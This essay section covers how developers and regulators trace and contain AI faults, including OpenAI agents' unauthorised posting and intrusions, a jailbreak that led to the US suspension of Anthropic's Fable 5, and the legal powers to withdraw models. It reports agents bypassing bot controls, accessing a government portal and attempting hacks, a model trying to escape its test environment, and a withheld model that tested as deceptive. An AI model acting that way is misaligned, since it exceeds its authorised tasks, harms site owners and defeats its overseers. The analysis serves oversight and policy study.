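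The researchers had two main clues to the source. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. The stronger clue was that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. OpenAI confirmed on September 5, after Reuters reported the story, that the agents were its own. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. So the researchers had discovered what OpenAI's staff already knew but the public, and perhaps the wiki's moderators, did not.

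An agent identifier would have made the researchers' investigation unnecessary. The identifier is a label that shows a website whose agent is visiting and which run it belongs to, and the developer signs it so that others can't forge it. With it, the moderators could have complained to OpenAI in June, and OpenAI could have looked up the run. The developer would have to attach the label to everything its agents send, because an agent that is already breaking rules can't be relied on to identify itself. Agents running on open weights would carry the label only if their operators wanted them to.

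Other traces also began with public records. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found almost 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests for one news article. The research group Transluce found that OpenAI agents had bypassed controls against automated visitors at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and linked two more cases to OpenAI. On September 25, researchers at Parse published a reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said the reconstruction was consistent with activity the company was already investigating, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*.

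These researchers succeeded because the agents had left traces that anyone could inspect. Most ordinary faults, such as a wrong dose in a hospital's records, leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot begin to track them.

#### Watermarks and model ancestry

When no log is available, a *watermark* might identify the model that wrote a text. In one kind of scheme, the developer secretly divides all words into two halves, and the model picks words from the first half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Suppose 60% of its words come from that half, compared with 50% in other text. In a text of n words, the excess is 0.1n, while the number varies by chance by about 0.5√n. The excess divided by the chance variation is

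0.1n / 0.5√n = 0.2√n.

The watermark's detection score is 4 for a 400-word text, which almost never happens by chance, and 1 for a 25-word text, which often does. A watermark could therefore identify the source of a long medical report but not of a single line that gives a dose. Rewording the text weakens the watermark, people who run open weights can switch it off, and it doesn't show who asked the question.

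If the fault turns up in a later model, investigators need a record of that model's ancestry, including both the model it started from and the models whose outputs it trained on, since traits can pass through apparently unrelated data. Within one company, this mostly takes good record-keeping. On Hugging Face, most models don't even list their parent model, so tracing would often fail at the first step.

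### What developers found when they searched

The Hugging Face intrusion led several developers to check their own records. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and Meta all found similar behaviour by their agents. The table's dates for Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI come from an essay by Gravestein.

| Made public in 2026 | Found by | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
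| July 28 | OpenAI | Four accounts on four further services |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three incidents in cybersecurity evaluations (it found a fourth in August) |
| August 6 | Meta | One incident with an unreleased model |
| August 7 | Moonshot AI | One incident |
| September 4 | Nightingale Collective | 15,000 to 18,000 posts, mainly on DseWiki |
| September 23 | OpenAI, in August; announced by Albanese | Access to an Australian government health portal in June |
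| September 25 | OpenAI | 53 images from ChatGPT users posted online |
| September 25 | Transluce | A failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website |
| September 30 | OpenAI | More than 100 organisations notified |

One person briefed on OpenAI's review estimated in mid-September that the company had found about two dozen incidents. Less than two weeks later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported a total for OpenAI and Anthropic about a thousand times as high. The two counts use different case definitions. Most incidents in the larger count are not known to have harmed anyone, and it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 incidents,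 and there might be nobody outside the company to notify.

A health department normally traces infections it did not cause, but a developer tracing its own agents may find things that embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits, which gives it a reason not to look too hard. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. The company also limited the outside review of the intrusion to roughly one week of activity. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. These reports go to a regulator and may not reach others affected, such as the owner of a small wiki.

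### Where the trail ends

How long a developer keeps its logs limits how many cases it can trace. If a fault has been live for D days when the developer recognises it, and the developer deletes its logs after L days, it can trace at most a share L/D of the cases, assuming they occur at a steady rate. If the fault went unnoticed for 90 days and logs are kept for 30, the developer can trace at most a third of the cases. If OpenAI had kept its agents' logs for only 30 days, it could not have discovered in mid-August what they had done in June.

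OpenAI could look back so far partly because the records came from its own training and testing. Records of customers' conversations are harder to keep, because a hospital or a law firm may refuse to use a model unless the developer stores nothing. Customers could keep the logs themselves instead. After a fault, the developer could send them a program to search the logs, and they would report back only the number of cases. No patient's notes would have to leave the hospital, but the method would depend on thousands of customers running the program.

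Privacy measures can also prevent a warning from reaching the person it concerns. OpenAI's agents had access to the 53 images because the company trains models on data from ChatGPT users. To protect these users, it first removes names, contact details and other identifying information. This should make it difficult to trace an image back to its owner, and therefore to tell the owner that it was online.

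#### Harm to people who never used the model

Some of the people affected do not appear in any log. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from air pollution research between *personal* exposure, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, and *ambient* exposure, such as having an algorithm set one's waiting time in an emergency department. The patients with the wrong doses had ambient exposure, because their doctors' software used the model. Parikh and colleagues cite a US survey in which 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% may still be exposed through a doctor, an insurer or a relative.

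Developers' logs are a poor basis for judging how much harm a model does. They cover only users, so they provide no comparison with people who don't use the model. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Users also differ from non-users before they start using the model. Teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which would make the chatbot look harmful even if it were not. The exposure also keeps changing, because developers update their models and a model adapts its answers to each person.

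Many harms are also common without AI, so even with complete logs, a developer could not tell which cases its model caused. Suppose 10 million people use a model, 2% of them would leave their jobs in a given month anyway, and an update that makes the model more flattering persuades another 2,000 to leave. The developer could find all 202,000 who left, but 99% of them would have left without the update, and many of the other 2,000 could not say whether the model had changed their decision.

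It may still be possible to estimate the total. Parikh and colleagues recommend studies that use differences between versions of a model, and a staged release creates such differences. If the developer gave the update to a random half of the users, about 101,000 of them would leave their jobs, compared with 100,000 in the other half. The difference between the halves would vary by chance by about 440, so an excess of 1,000 would probably be noticeable. In a release to 1% of users, the excess would be 20 and the chance variation about 44, so the excess would be too small to detect. Such a comparison could justify a rollback, but it would not identify the people to contact.

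### How much is tracing worth?

Most evidence that contact tracing works comes from models or from countries that took several measures at once. Juneau and colleagues rate the certainty of the observational evidence on COVID-19 as very low. In Singapore, tracers found 53 of the first 100 patients but had contacted only 13 of them by the day symptoms began. The United Kingdom spent £10 billion on a testing and tracing programme that may not have been effective.

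An accident in England provided better evidence. In late September and early October 2020, a spreadsheet error left 15,841 positive tests, around 20% of all cases at the time, out of the data that contact tracers used. The people who tested positive had still received their results, so the error mainly delayed the tracing of their contacts. By chance, some areas lost many more cases than others. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, compared these areas over the following six weeks. They estimated that cases traced properly were associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than the missing cases, which were traced late.

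That effect is much larger than in the simulations by Davis and colleagues, where good tracing lowered R by 6% to 13%. The figures measure different things, because preventing an infection in the first week also prevents the infections it would have caused by the sixth. The backlog may also have slowed the tracing of other people in the same areas, so part of the effect may have come from overload. But the comparison between areas is more convincing than most, since no official chose which areas would lose their tracing.

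The result applies to AI only where cases cause further cases. If R is 0.8, preventing one case prevents five, counting those that would have followed from it. If a model harms people who don't pass the harm on, finding one of them helps only that person, though this may still be well worth the money, as with the wrong prescriptions.

### Recall notices and data-breach letters

For harm from a common source, older comparisons fit better than contact tracing. A company that loses personal data, for example, has to work out whose data it was and write to those people, but it doesn't ask whom they have met.

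The list of people to warn can be easy to compile. In November 2025 an attacker copied data about holders of OpenAI API accounts from Mixpanel, which analysed use of OpenAI's website. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset, BeyondMachines reports, and the dataset showed whose information was in it. Notices can also be sent on a very large scale. By October 22, 2024, the American company Change Healthcare had sent about 100 million after a breach, according to a US health department statement quoted by DataBreaches (2024).

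Tracing works less well when data has passed through several companies. By August 2023, a security firm had counted 597 organisations and 39.7 million people affected by the MOVEit attacks. But a specialist who had responded to dozens of the attacks told Insurance Journal (2023) that they had probably affected thousands of companies, and that the exact number might never be known.

Breach letters are also slow. The State of Indiana (2025) publishes the date of each reported breach next to the date of the notice. In 14 consecutive entries from its alphabetical list, the delay ranged from 11 days to more than seven years, with a median of 135 days, including the time the companies took to notice the breach. These entries are not a representative sample, but a patient on the wrong dose could not wait anywhere near 135 days for a warning.

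Product recalls offer another approach. A food company usually doesn't know who ate its food, so it publishes a batch number and asks customers to check their cupboards. Each output of an AI model could similarly be stamped with the model's version and the date. The developer could then announce that doses calculated by version 2 between two dates may be wrong, and any pharmacist could check the prescriptions on file. The notice could reach patients unknown to the developer and the software firm, and neither would need to keep a log.

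Searching by the stamp alone would return far too many outputs, because most answers from a faulty version are correct. If one in 100,000 is wrong, the announcement has to narrow the search, for example to "doses that the doctor wrote with a decimal comma". People also lose the stamp when they copy a sentence into another document, and some will never see the announcement.

| Method | What the sender must know | Works best for | Fails when |
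| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact tracing | Who passed what to whom | Agents that pass on instructions; models trained on a faulty model's outputs | Nobody recorded the contacts, or they spread the fault faster than tracers work |
| Data-breach letter | Whose data or account was affected | Leaked conversations, images and passwords | Data was anonymised or passed through several companies |
| Recall notice | Which version produced the fault, and when | Wrong answers from a common source | People discard the stamp or miss the notice |

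For agents on a hosted service, searching their files may be simpler than tracing contacts. Health workers trace contacts partly because they can't test a whole country every day. A developer that stores its agents' files could search all of them for a harmful instruction at once, without finding out which agent had infected which. This would also catch cases whose contacts nobody recorded. It would miss agents whose files are on other companies' computers, and it could miss an instruction that changed as it spread, as some of the messages tracked by Papadopoulos and colleagues did. Finding those cases would still require a record of which agent read which file.

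## Who can order a withdrawal, and on how much evidence?

A decision to withdraw a model has to come before anyone traces the people it has harmed, often when there are only a few reports and nobody is sure the fault is real. Waiting for certainty may mean missing the chance to contain the fault early, but acting on every report would keep interrupting a service that many people rely on.

### Weighing a possible fault against the cost of a suspension

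Suppose a developer can find out whether a suspected fault is real by investigating for d days, and can suspend the model in the meantime. Suspending it makes sense if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the fault is real, H is the harm that the suspension would avert if it is, and C is the cost of doing without the model during the investigation. The developer and its customers pay C even if the alarm turns out to be false.

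H and C need a common unit, so suppose a day without the model does as much damage as 100 cases. If the fault is real and causes a steady 500 cases a day, H is 500d and C is 100d. The developer should then suspend the model if p is above 20%, however long the investigation takes. If the fault instead causes ten cases on the first day and the number of new cases doubles daily, H is 10 × (2^d − 1).

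| Length of investigation | Cost of suspension | Steady harm: cases averted | Suspend if p is above | Doubling harm: cases averted | Suspend if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 30 | Never worth it |
| 5 days | 500 | 2,500 | 20% | 310 | Never worth it |
| 7 days | 700 | 3,500 | 20% | 1,270 | 55% |
| 10 days | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 10,230 | 10% |
| 14 days | 1,400 | 7,000 | 20% | 163,830 | 0.9% |

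Delay matters much more when cases of a fault are doubling, so a developer that expects a long investigation of such a fault should suspend the model even if the fault is probably not real.

When harm doubles daily, looking only one day ahead can also mislead a manager. If p is 10%, waiting adds one expected case on the first day and two on the second, while a day's suspension is as harmful as 100 cases. Waiting therefore looks less harmful until the eighth day. That is too late if stopping the outbreak depends on tracing, because the tracers in the earlier example could handle at most 160 cases per generation, and with one generation a day this outbreak reaches that limit on day five.

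No outbreak doubles forever, and the simulated office assistants spread their planted goal much more slowly than this. The developer may also not know at first which kind of fault it is dealing with. It can still lower C by choosing a milder measure. In the steady example, a 2% probability is enough to justify switching everyone to an earlier version if the switch does only as much harm as ten cases a day.

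### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past such safeguards.

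Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

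Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next day. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the government had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

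#### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, because US rules can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a *deemed export*.

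Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, including its own employees, but it had no reliable way to check this in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

The government was worried about what people could do with Mythos once they got past the safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A senior official said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the advanced model's full cyber abilities (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'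 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. According to Sacks, in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the government asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that another official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken.

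Another reason may have been a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says officials did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

#### Anthropic's objections

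Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also produced code that exploited a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

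Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. The company doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release any new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

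Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked for the controls to be lifted. However, Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and had also made the comparison with other models itself.

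Both sides accepted that the technique worked, so they disagreed mainly about H, the harm that a suspension would avert, rather than p. If anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 averted almost no harm. If the technique was a first step towards everything Mythos can do, H might have been enormous, and even a small chance of that could have justified a suspension. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this technique added little, but they cannot rule out that somebody would have found a broader one soon afterwards.

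#### How the models came back

The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This time the permission included their foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, Lutnick lifted it for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

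By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

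#### Speed, cost and containment

Anthropic needed less than five hours to take the models offline after the order arrived, but users waited more than two weeks to get Fable 5 back. The disruption from a suspension therefore depends much more on how quickly the parties can agree on a repair than on the shutdown itself.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies that had built it into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Older Claude models stayed available and nobody had relied on the new ones for more than three days, which helped limit the disruption. The same order would probably have disrupted far more a year later.

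The suspension is weak evidence about containment because, as of June 12, Anthropic had received no report of a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. A harmless technique would have caused no damage even without the suspension. If the technique was dangerous, an attacker could have used it undetected during the first three days, and the shutdown would not have taken back what the attacker had learned.

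### What the law allows

#### Export controls in the United States

The order to Anthropic was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to Kessler, other departments do not have to review such letters, though they do review licence applications.

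Whether the department had the authority is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which has traditionally meant handing over material such as source code. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights. The department could reply that people can use large numbers of answers to train a copy of the model. But the rules exclude software in the form that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code, so the possibility of copying may not be enough.

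Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered all foreign nationals. On June 18, members of Congress asked for the factual basis for the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The order was challenged in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

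A presidential order of June 2 had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has other tools to limit the spread of a model if they don't take part. This makes the scheme less voluntary than it sounds. Developers still have no published standard for what evidence leads to an order.

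#### The European Union

The AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission to act on *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requests measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, though the Commission would probably want an evaluation then too.

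The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect in August 2025. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. Article 93 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

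The Commission began cautiously. In late August it sent more than 30 developers formal requests for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed other parts of the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now has sole oversight of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That includes a chatbot from a company that trains its own model,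 but not a dose calculator that a software firm built on another developer's model.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act allow the states to fine developers of frontier models, but neither law expressly empowers officials to withdraw a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. These include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 1, 2027. The version New York's legislature first passed would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

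#### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Power to withdraw a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No express power |
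| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | No express power |
| US export controls | None | In effect, through a licence requirement; legally disputed |

The deadlines of two to 15 days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, sets no deadline in days.

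The code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. A five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25, almost two weeks after the intrusion ended. A report that late can help regulators notice a pattern and warn others, but the developer itself has to contain a fast-moving fault.

Most ordinary faults would not require a report at all. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, probably met none of these definitions.

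### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision not to release

A model is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) includes a quote that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

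In the decision rule, C was low. No hospital needed a substitute, no partner had to switch off a copy, and the public could keep using OpenAI's earlier models. The company gave up revenue from a new product and some ground to its competitors, but a much smaller probability of a serious fault justified waiting than would have justified withdrawing the model once people were using it. H may also have been high, because a model that strays from its authorised tasks is more dangerous when customers run it as an agent.

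OpenAI made its decision before the first public case, which is as early as a company can act for its users. The decision would not have prevented an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Nobody can tell how much harm it averted either, because an unreleased model cannot harm the public whether OpenAI was right or too cautious.

### False alarms and commercial pressure

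A developer that follows the decision rule will often suspend models that turn out to be sound. If it acts whenever p reaches 20%, and p is close to that level in most alarms, about four out of five suspensions will involve sound models. Customers and journalists will see those suspensions as unnecessary, even though each was sensible given the evidence at the time. After a few of them, managers may demand stronger evidence before acting, although the reasons for acting early haven't changed.

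Anthropic made the same choice on a smaller scale with Fable 5's classifiers. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones, and many users complained. Wrongly blocking one request does far less harm than wrongly shutting down a model, so developers can tolerate many more false alarms from a filter.

As customers come to depend on a model, C rises and so does the probability needed to act. In the steady example, if the harm from a day's suspension grew from 100 cases to 400, the developer would need to be 80% sure instead of 20%. Customers can help keep C low. Cornelißen advises software teams to build their products so that they can switch models just by changing settings, and to rehearse the switch once. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every place where their software calls the affected models.

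A company also bears the cost of a withdrawal more directly than the harm from a fault. If it counted the full cost of a suspension but only a fifth of the harm, because most of the harm falls on other people, then in the steady example it would wait until it was certain. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep Fable 5 available, since investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't show its technical objections were wrong, and its later tests supported them.

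Governments can err in the other direction, by suspending a model too readily. An official who counts the whole harm but only a fifth of the cost would suspend the model at a probability of 4%. Officials may also have political motives. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls, but such a denial is hard to check when the letter is confidential and was written within a day. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between trusting firms with huge commercial incentives and accepting secretive government decisions.

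### Deciding in advance

Both biases are easier to resist if the parties agree on the rules, including how a withdrawn model can return, before a particular model is in dispute. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is an example of an advance commitment.

No such agreement existed for jailbreaks in June 2026, so Anthropic and the government had to argue about severity in a single afternoon. Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others can find the technique. The first two scores roughly measure the harm from each case and the other two how fast cases might multiply, so together they roughly estimate H.

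Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on this scale's first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. But a developer that scores jailbreaks in its own model has an interest in low scores, so the scores would be more credible if they came from a government laboratory or an independent group. A scale also needs thresholds that trigger action early enough. Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, but its example of that class is a jailbreak already being used to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

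A company can rewrite its commitments when they become expensive, unless a regulator has made them binding. Staff can also understate the severity of an alert to avoid a pause. If every outside report led to a suspension, a competitor could take a rival's model off the market by finding one minor jailbreak. The developer could instead take an intermediate step, such as sending the affected kind of request to an older model while others check the report. This would have been awkward with Fable 5, because a request to fix flaws in code looks much like ordinary programming.

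The strongest reason for commitments is that, when cases keep doubling, acting achieves most on the days when waiting seems least harmful. A developer could commit to pausing a group of agents once new cases have doubled three days in a row, after adjusting for any growth in use. In the doubling example, this would happen on day four, after 150 cases and a day before the outbreak reached the tracers' limit.
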